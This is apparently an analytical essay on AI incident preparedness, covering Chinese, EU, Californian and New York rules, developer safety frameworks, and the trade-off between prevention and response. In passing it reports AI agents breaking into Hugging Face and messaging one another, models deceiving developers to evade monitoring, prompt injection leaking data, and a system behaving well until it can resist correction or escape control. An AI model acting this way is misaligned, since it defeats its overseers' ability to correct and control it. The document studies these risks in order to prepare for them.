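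If an AI incident did qualify, the plan would require the organisation involved to act immediately to control the situation and report it truthfully. Local authorities would arrange relief, compensation, psychological help and legal services for the people affected. After the most serious events, national investigators would establish the cause, decide who was responsible and propose improvements. The plan also requires agencies to hold regular drills, and officials who neglect them can face sanctions. It covers the unforeseen about as far as a plan can, by requiring officials to raise the response level decisively for improbable, high-risk events outside normal experience.

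One weakness is that the same investigation produces both the lessons and the grounds for punishment, which blameless reviews try to keep apart.

China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, adapted the four phases to AI in its September 2025 guidelines for companies that offer generative AI services. MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025) reports that the guidelines sort incidents into ten categories, which come from an existing cybersecurity standard. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*, a newsletter from a Chinese social enterprise, describes three main types: harmful or illegal content, data leaks and tampering, and cyberattacks.

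The guidelines also sort incidents into four levels of severity, based on the importance of the service and its data, the company's business losses, and the harm to society. Level 1, the most severe, includes AI misinformation on a scale that threatens national security. Level 2 includes mass leaks of sensitive personal data. Companies should report incidents at levels 1 to 3 immediately and level 4 incidents routinely, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guide on generated AI service security*.

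In each phase, a company has different work to do:

1. Preparedness: it sets up a response team, decides how staff should escalate a problem, trains them and holds drills.
2. Monitoring and early warning: it watches the model's inputs, outputs and traffic in real time, with automatic alerts.
3. Response: it assesses the incident, activates its plan, contains the harm (for example by suspending the service), notifies regulators, and restores and tests the service.
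4. Review and improvement: it audits what happened and updates its strategy, manuals and training.

In the national law, the last phase is recovery and reconstruction, which includes looking after victims. Here it is review and improvement, which is meant to make a recurrence less likely. Restoring the service has moved into the response phase, and neither Concordia AI nor Digital Policy Alert mentions any provision for compensating users.

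The incident with the chatbot that gave wrong doses would be hard to classify under these guidelines. Its answers were not obviously illegal, nobody leaked data and nobody attacked the model, so the company would have to choose one of the remaining categories. It might also rate the incident too low, because the poisoning of a few children would do little damage to its business and would not threaten the nation.

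The guidelines are mostly advice, and the firmer duty is again to report incidents. DLA Piper's *New stricter and 4 hour data breach reporting requirements for certain incidents* (2025) describes Chinese rules that took effect on 1 November 2025. The rules cover harm to networks, information systems, and the data and business applications in them, including harm from software defects. They might not cover a chatbot that gives parents bad advice while running normally.

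Concordia AI points out that the guidelines refer only briefly to AI-driven cyberattacks and do not mention loss of control. By September 2026, however, China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control as a risk, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*.

Zhang and colleagues want China to require tests for dangerous capabilities, with safety measures that depend on the results. This would mainly strengthen the first two phases. They write that they are more interested in fire-resistant building codes than in fire escapes, though they also suggest blameless reviews and regular exercises for the later phases.

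### The EU's deadlines and powers

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents and the measures they take to address them. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out how to do this. Developers don't have to sign the Code, but those that don't must show another way that they comply with the Act. The deadlines for a first report run from when the developer becomes aware of the incident.

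| What the model has led to | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Someone's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), the reporting deadline starts running once a developer reasonably suspects that its model caused a disruption, even without proof.

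The shortest deadline suits a failing power grid, where authorities may have to help within days. The longest is much less useful for limiting harm. The chatbot in the earlier example gave wrong doses for 31 hours. If a child had become seriously ill but survived, the developer could have waited 15 days before telling the EU's AI Office. By then the office could do little for that child, but it could still warn other developers, so a report this late mainly helps make similar incidents less likely.

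The Code is more helpful on preparing for an investigation. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission reasons that information about the lead-up to an incident is often scattered and easily overwritten before anyone realises it matters. Developers should therefore track it before anything goes wrong. These records could also help a developer find the people its model has harmed, though the Code requires them for reporting, not for repairing harm.

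Under the Code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies less reluctant to report. Act legal's lawyers are not sure this principle will hold in practice. It would do little to reassure companies if victims' lawyers or regulators could use every report as a confession, and the EU has had few cases so far that could test it.

Under the Code, a developer that no longer considers a model's systemic risk acceptable should also take measures such as restricting, withdrawing or recalling it. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* adds that companies should allocate responsibility for these risks clearly, with senior managers overseeing them where appropriate. These provisions cover authority, one of the five tests of a separate stage, but not a rehearsed rollback or a list of customers to warn.

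Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules. Its powers include requesting information, obtaining access to models and recalling them, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A recall could not remove copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded. So far the Commission has mainly asked questions, including of OpenAI and Anthropic after their models broke into other organisations' systems.

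Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* explains that another article of the Act sets separate reporting rules for high-risk AI systems, a category that depends on what people use a system for. A company that builds a medical product on someone else's model may therefore have different duties from the model's developer for the same incident.

### What counts as an incident in California and New York

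California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the developer tests for dangerous capabilities, what precautions it takes when a model has them, and how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. A developer could meet the incident requirement with a page of general statements, since the law sets no maximum time for withdrawing a model and requires no drills.

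The law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. It has to be one of the following:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

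Zhang and colleagues define a catastrophe as at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage, which they consider consistent with SB 53. The wrong doses could therefore kill several children without counting as a critical safety incident. The flattering ChatGPT update and Grok's sexualised images probably wouldn't count either. The agents that broke into Hugging Face injured nobody, so that incident would count only if it qualified as deception.

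Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, which also coordinates the state's response to earthquakes and wildfires. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert the authorities within 24 hours. Zhang and colleagues believe this would let the state mount a rapid emergency response, but it could do so only if the officials who receive the call know what to ask the developer to do.

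New York's RAISE Act is nearly identical to California's law in its text but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Penalties for repeated violations can reach $3 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million in California. The governor signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. A federal executive order issued the same month opposed state regulation of AI, but Zhang and colleagues note that overriding these laws would generally take an act of Congress.

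A developer that plans only for the incidents it must report in these two states would be unprepared for most of the incidents that have happened. Neither state is trying to regulate every faulty chatbot, and a narrow definition keeps minor reports from overwhelming officials.

### Federal plans in the United States

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI, so federal planning mostly concerns what agencies would do. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 covers incident response as part of a much broader programme to promote AI. Four months later, *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), called the Action Plan an ambitious foundation but a "high-level blueprint". The plan left open who would carry out many of its measures and with what authority.

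CNAS wanted AI companies to help update the incident playbooks of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. It also recommended regular tabletop exercises, in which officials and companies talk through an imagined emergency, and a process for reviewing real incidents. These proposals would address limiting harm and reducing recurrence, but not compensating victims.

CNAS's main argument is likely to appeal to a government that dislikes regulation. The accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl set nuclear power back for decades, and an AI disaster could do the same to AI. If the government can contain an incident competently, a single failure is less likely to cause a panic. CNAS also doubts that voluntary cooperation will be enough, because companies have little commercial reason to manage risks to national security and will have more to lose from openness as competition increases.

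The federal Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act requires operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents to CISA, typically within 24 to 72 hours, according to an analysis in Tech Policy Press (2024). The analysis argues that an AI company would also have to report such an attack if it knew its model was involved. But the law does not require a comprehensive response plan, and the federal guidance that might help a company write one is not binding.

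Chatham House, a British think tank, argues that governments should also decide on emergency powers before a crisis. Officials might be able to demand data from a company quickly or restrict its system temporarily, subject to the courts and transparency rules. The powers would take effect automatically when certain conditions were met, much like the rebuilding rules a town adopts before a flood.

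For unforeseeable incidents, governments would do better to define the conditions by an incident's consequences. A rule that applies when an AI system disables a hospital works whatever caused the failure, while a rule about one kind of cyberattack may never apply. Chatham House also recommends drafting international agreements in advance. It cites an American draft on phasing down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of greenhouse gases, which was ready years before countries had the political will to agree on the Kigali Amendment in 2016.

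### What companies promise

Most leading developers have published a safety framework that commits them to certain safeguards if a model becomes dangerous enough. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and twelve companies had one by December 2025. Zhang and colleagues also report that eight of the twenty companies that promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish a framework had not done so.

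The triggers in these frameworks are mainly model capabilities. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for what models can do in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has had thresholds for weapons engineering and automated AI research. When a model approaches a threshold, the company strengthens its security, filters more of the model's answers or holds back the release. Google DeepMind also promises to share information with the appropriate authorities when a model reaches a critical level.

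These measures are all useful preparation for a model that is becoming more dangerous, and most of them are preventive. But a model well below every threshold can still cause a serious incident. For example, a chatbot with little ability in biology can confuse milligrams with grams. A framework meant to cover incidents also needs triggers based on what has gone wrong, such as a hospital's report or a sudden rise in complaints.

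In December 2024, the Tech Policy Press analysis found that the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all lacked clear, detailed plans for incidents after release. That criticism is now partly out of date. OpenAI had a written response plan by the summer of 2026 and began filling gaps in the plan after the break-in. SB 53 also requires large developers to publish some account of how they would respond to incidents.

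The criticism still applies to what outsiders can check. Zhang and colleagues' 2026 account of the frameworks covers thresholds, safeguards and notices to governments, but describes no promise to hold drills or compensate victims. The most specific promises about response, such as OpenAI's 30-minute limits for dealing with an alarm, came after an incident showed they were needed. It is harder to tell how well Anthropic and Google DeepMind have prepared, because either may have a good plan that it hasn't published.

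Companies can also withdraw their promises. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause the development of its models if its safety measures were inadequate. It cited a collective action problem: a company that stops alone may fall behind competitors that carry on. METR's policy director worried that without clear thresholds, the risk could rise gradually without ever setting off an alarm. A company could also drop a promise to withdraw a faulty model, which is likewise hardest to keep when competitors do not follow. This is a good reason to put the most important duties into law.

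### How 24 countries compare

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed how well 24 countries had prepared for risks from advanced AI. The conference is a Chinese-led organisation, and researchers from two Beijing institutions and the University of Cambridge led the work. They used public documents to place each country in one of five tiers on each of 22 indicators, and describe the top two tiers as "relatively stable arrangements". The table gives the most relevant indicators.

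| Indicator | Share of countries in the top two tiers |
|---|---|
| Monitoring of risk signals | About two-thirds |
| Incident response, recovery and review | About 40 percent |
| Cross-border information sharing and exercises | Under 30 percent |
| Incident reporting and sharing of near misses | About a quarter |
| Control over deployment, including suspension and withdrawal | About a fifth |

More countries have solid arrangements for monitoring (about 16 of the 24) than for responding to an incident (about ten) or controlling deployment (about five). The researchers conclude that detection, response and review need closer links.

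The ten countries behind the 40 percent figure may not all have rehearsed their plans. To reach the second-highest tier for incident response, a country needs an emergency plan that covers AI, some arrangement for coordination, review or recovery, and either an exercise or experience handling a real incident. A country can reach even the highest tier without holding an exercise. The cross-border indicator is stricter, since its top two tiers require a country to have taken part in a multinational exercise with an AI scenario since 2024. No more than seven countries met this and the other conditions.

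This assessment, too, leaves out repair. It covers records of systems returning to service, but none of its 130 detailed indicators concerns compensation for victims. It also relies on what governments publish, so a country with an excellent but secret plan would do badly. The researchers give no overall scores or rankings, and warn that finding no evidence of an arrangement doesn't prove that none exists.

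### Evidence that the plans have been used

China has used its early-warning system for AI, although not for a catastrophe. In early 2026 many Chinese companies and local governments adopted OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. In March, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, the national cybersecurity emergency team warned that the agent might misunderstand its user and delete important emails or data, and that instructions hidden in a web page could make it leak information. A week later the Ministry of State Security published advice titled "Safe Lobster Farming Manual". Regulators also restricted OpenClaw's use in government agencies and state-owned companies.

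Nobody could recall OpenClaw, because people were running their own copies. The authorities quickly warned users and restricted official use, which were among the few options left. The episode is good evidence that monitoring and early warning work in China, but it is little evidence of whether a company there could contain a serious incident in its own model.

Developers have also used some of their measures. To limit harm, Google paused Gemini's ability to generate images of people in February 2024 after it produced faulty ones. In May 2025, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards as a preventive measure, because it couldn't clearly rule out that the model had reached a dangerous threshold. This decision shows that a trigger set in advance can lead a company to act before anyone is certain of the danger.

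There is much less public evidence of drills. The Chinese guidelines recommend them and CNAS wants the US government to hold them regularly, but these recommendations don't show that anyone has held one. Without drills, even a detailed plan may be what Clarke called a fantasy document. The World Internet Conference suggests learning from public health. In April 2026 the World Health Organization ran Polaris II, an exercise in which several countries tested how they would share information, mobilise staff and coordinate across borders in an outbreak.

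OpenAI's plan has faced the most severe test, the break-in at Hugging Face. A drill based on the messages that agents began leaving one another in May might have revealed beforehand that the protocol was missing.

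## When prevention has to come first

A developer has to divide its safety budget between preventing incidents and preparing to respond to them. Disaster researchers' estimates of the value of early protection are high, but they come from hazards that people already understood, and none covers a disaster from which nobody could recover.

### Six dollars for every dollar

The best-known estimate, from the National Institute of Building Sciences' *Mitigation Saves* (2019), is that federal mitigation grants save society $6 for every $1 spent. The study examined 23 years of grants from FEMA and two other federal agencies. The grants paid for work such as buying out houses that kept flooding, adding storm shutters and strengthening buildings against earthquakes. This work cost $27.4 billion and should eventually save $157.9 billion.

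Avoided deaths, injuries and cases of post-traumatic stress make up 43 percent of the savings. The institute expects the grants to prevent about 600 deaths and a million non-fatal injuries, and it puts a dollar value on each. People can reasonably disagree about those values, but even without them the savings are more than three times the cost. The ratio of savings to cost varies by hazard, from 7 to 1 for river floods to 3 to 1 for earthquakes and wildfires. According to PreventionWeb, Pew analysed earlier data from the institute by state and found ratios from 3.26 in California to 6.81 in Kansas.

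These savings are forecasts that can be checked only after a disaster strikes a protected place. FEMA made such checks in 22 studies over about 20 years, according to *Disaster Resilience* (2021), a report by Congress's auditor, GAO. Fifteen covered floods, six covered hurricanes, one covered a tornado, and none covered an earthquake or a wildfire. The research institute RAND points out that FEMA also pays only for projects whose expected benefits at least equal their costs, so the average is weak evidence of what the next, less promising project would save. FEMA staff also reviewed the study, although the full report, the National Institute of Building Sciences' *Natural Hazard Mitigation Saves* (2019), describes the result as independent.

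The result also depends on the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which analysts reduce the value of future savings. FEMA lowered its rate for mitigation projects from 7 to 3.1 percent in May 2024 and raised it back to 7 in July 2025, according to *Benefit-Cost Analysis (BCA)*, a news page for floodplain managers. Suppose a storm drain costs $2 million and prevents $100,000 of damage a year for fifty years. At 3.1 percent, those savings are worth about $2.5 million today, so the drain passes FEMA's test. It fails at 7 percent because the savings are worth only about $1.4 million.

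The institute arrived at its six-to-one figure by comparing mitigation with doing nothing, and it included grants that towns received only after a disaster, so the figure doesn't show that a dollar spent before a disaster does as much good as six dollars spent afterwards. GAO found that FEMA committed over $11 billion to mitigation between 2010 and 2018, and that about 88 percent of this went through programmes that pay out after disasters. Much of the evidence for prevention is therefore evidence for reducing recurrence after a first disaster.

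### Why voters reward relief

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, looked for a political reason why the US government spent so little on preparedness. Between 1985 and 2004 it spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on disaster relief and $195 million on preparedness. Their broad definition of preparedness includes flood defences, training and mitigation grants, even grants that follow a disaster.

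They compared each county's vote for the president's party with the disaster money the county had received in the previous three years, across about 3,100 counties and five elections from 1988 to 2004. They allowed for each county's usual leanings and for the national mood at each election. Relief spending won votes, at about $27,000 each, while preparedness spending had no detectable effect. Voters responded only to relief that went directly to individuals, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, and not to grants to local governments for clearing debris.

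Healy and Malhotra also estimated what preparedness was worth:

1. When preparedness spending over the previous two presidential terms was 1 percent higher, damage in the current term was about 0.105 percent lower.
2. Damage averaged $47 billion a term, so this reduction came to about $49.4 million. One percent of the spending was $6.7 million.
3. Each dollar therefore prevented about $7.37 of damage in a single term.
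4. The protection continues into later terms, but it wears out, and savings in the future are worth less than savings today. With 6 percent wear and 4 percent interest a year, the total comes to about $15.

The statistical margin of error in the first step alone puts this figure anywhere from roughly $3 to $27. It is also an average, like the institute's $6, and the next project may well be less urgent than the ones the government chose first. It counts only damage to property and crops, which may be why spending on better response, such as training for emergency crews, showed no clear effect of its own. A well-trained crew can rescue a family from a house that burns down anyway. Healy and Malhotra say they don't know the best mix of relief and preparedness, only that politicians have almost no electoral reason to look for it.

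Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, argue that voters do care about prevention. In their national surveys, large majorities preferred it to relief and supported it even if it meant higher taxes or cuts elsewhere. Survey answers may not match votes, but the researchers also found that ballot measures on disaster prevention were as likely to pass as other measures. They suggest that voters hear less about prevention than relief because relief follows an event that is already in the news. A voter may therefore want flood defences without knowing which president paid for them.

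Funding for prevention is easy to cut. In 2024 the borough of Highlands, New Jersey, learned that it would receive $12 million towards a $16 million plan for drains, pumps and wetlands, from a FEMA programme that pays for protection before a disaster. The Trump administration called the programme "wasteful and ineffective" and cancelled it in 2025, before any of the money had arrived (Brey 2026, *When Federal Resilience Grants Disappear*). After states sued, FEMA invited applications again in March 2026, according to GAO.

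A disaster can make prevention popular for a while. In 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina, 64 percent of California's voters approved a $4.1 billion bond for flood control. Late that year, according to Healy and Malhotra, 30 percent of New Orleans residents placed levees and pumps among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 percent of the city's voters named flood protection as their top concern. The questions differed, so the real drop was probably smaller. Still, an AI company that plans to pay for making a repeat incident less likely would be wise to commit the money within weeks of the first one, while its managers are still worried.

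### Why the figures apply only to known hazards

To work out what a flood barrier saves, analysts need to know how often the river floods, how much damage a flood does and how much of that damage the barrier would prevent. The institute could estimate these numbers for floods, wind, earthquakes and wildfires because people have recorded such events for generations. Healy and Malhotra relied on a database of past disasters. Analysts have none of these three numbers for a hazard that nobody has identified.

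Nobody can promise a six-to-one return on preventing unforeseeable AI incidents. But once there are enough cases of a familiar fault, such as chatbots giving wrong doses of medicine, insurers could estimate how often it happens and what it costs, and a developer could compare the price of a test with the harm it prevents. These estimates will require better records than the existing databases of AI incidents, which consist largely of news reports.

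### Moral hazard

Even a response that saves more than it costs can do harm by making people careless about losses that others will bear, an effect called moral hazard. The strength of this effect depends on the setting. In a large American experiment that began in the 1970s, researchers randomly assigned families to different health insurance plans, and families with free care used considerably more of it. But when Hudson and colleagues (2017) studied disaster insurance in Germany and the United States, they found no sign that insured households prepared less than uninsured ones. A family that would lose its photographs and spend months in a hotel has good reason to prevent flooding, even if insurance covers the repairs.

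An AI developer has less reason to be careful because much of the harm from an incident falls on other people. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, developers currently bear only part of the potential cost of the risks they create. Suppose a developer could earn an extra $4 million by releasing a model a month early, without its final tests, but with a 10 percent chance of an incident that would cause $100 million of harm. If the developer had to pay for half of that harm, its expected loss would be $5 million, more than it would gain, so it would wait and finish the tests.

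Now suppose the developer improves its response, so that the same incident would do only $60 million of harm. Its own expected loss falls to $3 million, and it releases the model early. The early release brings a gain of $4 million but $6 million of expected harm in total, so the better response has left people worse off.

These numbers are invented, and whether AI developers behave this way is still guesswork. But the example suggests that it makes more sense to hold developers liable for all of the harm than to keep them bad at responding. If the developer had to pay for all of it, its expected loss would be $6 million even after it improved its response, and it would still wait.

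### The levee effect

Prevention can encourage risk too. In the 1940s the geographer Gilbert White pointed out that flood defences led Americans to build on flood plains. A levee stops the small floods that used to keep people away, so people build houses behind it. When a flood eventually tops the levee, it damages many more houses.

Suppose a river floods 100 houses once every ten years, an average of 10 houses a year. A levee that stops all but the once-a-century flood reduces the average to 1. If the town then builds another 900 houses on the same land, the average returns to 10 a year, and all 1,000 houses flood at once. The levee may still have been worth building, since 900 more families have had somewhere to live, but it has not reduced the expected damage.

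Ferdous and colleagues (2020) found this pattern along the Jamuna River in Bangladesh, where they compared four areas with different levels of flood protection. Population had grown faster in the better-protected areas, and the death rate in the 2017 floods was higher there. Four areas are a small sample, and engineers may have chosen to protect places that were already growing. The planner Raymond Burby argued in 2006 that federal levees in New Orleans had encouraged people to build on low-lying land that flooded during Katrina.

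With AI, the levee effect seems more likely among customers than among developers. If a chatbot gave a wrong dose every week, hospitals would soon stop using it or check every answer. But with only one wrong dose in three years, a hospital might stop checking, partly because of the developer's good record, and the next wrong answer would reach a patient. A hospital can guard against this by having a pharmacist check a sample of answers indefinitely, though it will be tempted to cut that job after two years without an error.

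The levee effect is a drawback of successful prevention, and moral hazard is a drawback of successful response, so a developer can't avoid both by choosing one kind of work over the other.

### Fire-resistant buildings and fire escapes

People who put prevention first are mostly thinking of catastrophes. Zhang and colleagues, who prefer measures like fire-resistant building codes to measures like fire escapes, write about two kinds of AI emergency: an AI system gives somebody the knowledge to build weapons of mass destruction, or it evades its creators' control, copies itself and gathers power. For them, emergency preparedness means making such events less likely.

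They argue that either event could do as much harm as a major natural disaster, or more. Before anyone is hurt, developers can test for the abilities that would make such an event possible, and they can commit in advance to particular safeguards if a model has them. Waiting for the harm to happen would therefore be reckless.

Protection against disasters is often cheaper to build in than to add later. The National Institute of Building Sciences estimates that adopting the latest building codes saves $11 for every $1 spent, compared with $4 for strengthening existing private buildings. The two figures cover different work, so they offer only some support for this.

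For open-weight models, adding safeguards later may not be possible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that the risks spread irreversibly once a developer has released the weights. It describes careful filtering of the training data as currently the hardest safeguard to remove from a released model. Developers have to do this filtering before they train the model.

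The fire analogy isn't quite right, however. A fire-resistant wall limits the harm from a fire that has already started, by keeping it from reaching the next flat, but it doesn't prevent the fire. Builders have to install the wall in advance, but the same is true of a fire escape. A more practical difficulty is that tests for dangerous abilities cover only the dangers somebody has thought to test for, so they are a much better defence against a known catastrophe than an unforeseeable one.

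### When accidents are frequent

Jackson considers futures in which AI accidents are common but never threaten human survival. He argues that countries and companies racing to develop AI should care about its net benefit, meaning its benefits minus the losses from accidents. A runner-up that handles accidents better could then overtake the winner.

He illustrates this with a runner-up whose costs are only 5 percent lower. The table shows how that could work with invented numbers. In it, AI brings each country benefits of 100 a year, and the runner-up starts five years late.

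| Leader's yearly cost from accidents | Leader's net benefit | Runner-up's net benefit | When the runner-up overtakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 a year | 81 a year | After 400 years |
| 96 | 4 a year | 8.8 a year | After about 4 years |
| 104 | −4 a year | 1.2 a year | At once |

A small advantage in resilience is therefore decisive only if accidents cancel out nearly all the benefits of AI. If accidents do little damage, the head start is worth far more. Jackson accepts that managing risk is less critical in that case, but argues that resilience is a sensible hedge because nobody knows how damaging accidents will be.

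Many of the measures Jackson recommends would prevent accidents as well as reduce the damage. Companies can limit how fast their AI agents act, for example by capping the number of orders an agent can place in an hour. Infrastructure operators can keep a way of working without AI. People who let an agent manage their finances can keep some money in an account it can't reach. So he is objecting to the idea that safety only slows a competitor down, rather than arguing for response over prevention.

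One obstacle is that accidents spread from company to company. A firm that spends heavily on protecting itself may still lose a week's business because a supplier's AI agent misbehaved, so each firm has a reason to wait for the others to act first. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, researchers saw the same problem with protecting infrastructure and suggested that businesses work together. Jackson adds that regional or national governments could take the lead.

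He also acknowledges that a competitive advantage may seem irrelevant if humanity's survival is at stake. His reply to the prevention-first view therefore applies to ordinary accidents and serious disasters, but not to the events that worry the view's most committed supporters.

### How little anyone has tested resilience

Resilience measures can give a country an advantage only if they work. *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides these measures into those that resist a shock, absorb it, help people recover from it and help them adapt afterwards. A company dealing with a cyberattack, for example, can require a second proof of identity at login, isolate infected computers, restore its files from offline backups and report the attack so that others can learn from it.

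*International AI Safety Report 2026* finds little concrete evidence about how well such measures work against harm from AI. Most are at an early stage or have had no systematic evaluation, and the report's examples come from risks that did not involve AI. Research on disasters, health and climate suggests that resilience measures can help, but their effect depends on the details. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still late because airline staff couldn't get to work by road or rail. Testing only an airport's own recovery would not have revealed this problem.

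Some defences could also help attackers. An AI tool that finds software flaws can help a company repair its programs, but it can also help a criminal break into them. There has also been little funding for research into what works. Britain's AI Security Institute has awarded up to £4 million in grants for protecting society from AI risks, while private investment in generative AI came to $33.9 billion in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion, but resilience is only one of several causes that money will support.

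These measures may still work. Offline backups, for example, protect a company's files regardless of how a criminal wrote the malicious software. But a developer shouldn't release a riskier model on the assumption that society can cope, because hardly anyone has checked whether it can.

### Dividing a budget

The choice between prevention and response can depend entirely on whether a developer counts rare catastrophes. Suppose ordinary incidents with its models cost an average of $15 million a year and catastrophes an average of $10 million, such as from a 1 percent yearly chance of a $1 billion loss. The developer can afford one of two equally priced programmes. One would improve prevention, making both kinds of event rarer. The other would improve response, cutting the cost of ordinary incidents by 40 percent, but catastrophes would happen too fast for it to help.

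| Expected yearly cost, in millions of dollars | Ordinary incidents | Catastrophes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither programme | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Better prevention | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Better response | 9 | 10 | 19 |

Prevention is $4 million a year cheaper than response when catastrophes are counted. Without them, response would be cheaper, at $9 million a year against $10 million. A company that plans from its own records is likely to leave catastrophes out, because it hasn't had one yet.

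The chance of a catastrophe is very uncertain, but the developer may not need a precise estimate. If catastrophes cost an average of *C* million dollars a year and prevention halves this, the total yearly cost in millions is 10 + *C*/2 with prevention and 9 + *C* with response. Prevention is better when *C* is more than 2, which for a $1 billion loss means a yearly chance above 0.2 percent. Managers who put the chance at 1 percent and 5 percent would both choose prevention, while one who put it at 0.1 percent would choose response.

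The result also depends on the assumption that response cannot reduce catastrophic losses. If response could avert 40 percent of those losses as well, the two programmes would be equally good. A developer with more money could buy both. If their effects combine, response would cut the ordinary losses that remain after prevention from $10 million to $6 million, bringing total losses to $11 million. Adding response is worthwhile if it costs less than the $4 million a year it saves.

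### Irreversible harm

A harm is irreversible if no amount of spending can restore what people have lost. Many irreversible harms are not catastrophes, and people can still do a good deal after most of them. The table shows what they can still do in four cases.

| Event | Harm limitation | Repair | Recurrence reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot goes offline for a day | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A wrong dose kills a child | For other children | Money for the family, but no real repair | Yes |
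| A developer publishes the weights of a dangerous model | Only outside the model | Only for some victims of its misuse | For later models |
| People permanently lose control of an AI system | No | No | No |

Only an irreversible loss of control rules out every kind of after-the-fact mitigation. *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as a situation in which nobody can direct an AI system any longer and regaining control would be "extremely costly" or "impossible". Gruetzemacher treats these as two separate problems. People need a plan for recovery if it is extremely costly, but such a plan is useless if recovery is impossible, so they can only try to prevent that situation beforehand. Gruetzemacher notes that an impossible recovery would not always mean extinction, since people might survive with little say over their future.

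The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the general argument about such events in *Existential Risks* (2002), which concerns disasters that would wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. He wrote that they leave "no opportunity to learn from errors". Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, apply similar reasoning to AI in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Put together, the argument is roughly this:

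1. People have made most technologies safe by trial and error, as when investigators study a plane crash and engineers change the design.
2. This works only if somebody survives the error and is still able to correct it.
3. An AI system far more capable than people could kill everyone or take control permanently.
4. Experience with weaker systems does not reliably show how such a system would behave, because the weaker ones never had the chance to succeed.
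5. Therefore, the safeguards on such a system have to work the first time.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare building superhuman AI to launching a space probe. Engineers can test a probe on the ground for years, but they can't reach it after launch, and probes have been lost to faults that appeared only in flight. They think nobody is close to being able to build superhuman AI safely, and they want governments to stop the work by international agreement. Wildavsky's advice to learn from small failures would not help if the first failure left no chance to try again.

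### Objections to the argument from irreversibility

The fourth premise is the easiest to attack, because weaker systems do give warnings. The break-in at Hugging Face by AI agents was a vivid one. If AI abilities improve gradually, developers may see many survivable failures before they face one they can't survive, and each should teach them something about the next system. But a warning is useful only if people act on it, and OpenAI's staff let the test continue after the alert on 27 June. A system that understood its position might also behave well until it was strong enough to resist correction. So incidents can teach developers a lot, but they can't show that the safeguards will hold against a system more capable than any yet tested.

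Other critics doubt that an AI system could take control permanently, or would try to. *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that its contributing experts disagree about how severe the risks may become. The probability matters even when the loss would be total, though some people argue that it hardly does. If extinction counted as infinitely bad, a one-in-a-trillion chance of it would justify closing every hospital to pay for prevention, and almost nobody accepts this. A final catastrophe deserves far more weight than a billion-dollar loss, so a much smaller chance of it justifies prevention, but someone still has to estimate that chance.

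The most serious objection is that prevention needs foresight too. A targeted safeguard will miss an unforeseeable incident, and if the incident is also final, no response will be possible afterwards.

However, some preventive measures don't depend on knowing the mechanism. A developer can run a model without internet access, limit the equipment it controls, release it to a few users at a time or decide not to build it. These measures restrict what can happen whatever goes wrong, just as a town's buses are useful in an evacuation whatever its cause. In the care home, a thermostat outside the model's control could have kept every bedroom above 16 degrees, even though nobody had anticipated dead batteries.

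Such restrictions also prevent harmless and useful things. A model without internet access can't book a flight, and a delayed model can't help researchers find a medicine this year. More than a few of these restrictions would be hard to justify for a chatbot that answers questions about heating. The case is much stronger for a system that might be able to resist its developer, because the developer can relax limits later but might not be able to add them.
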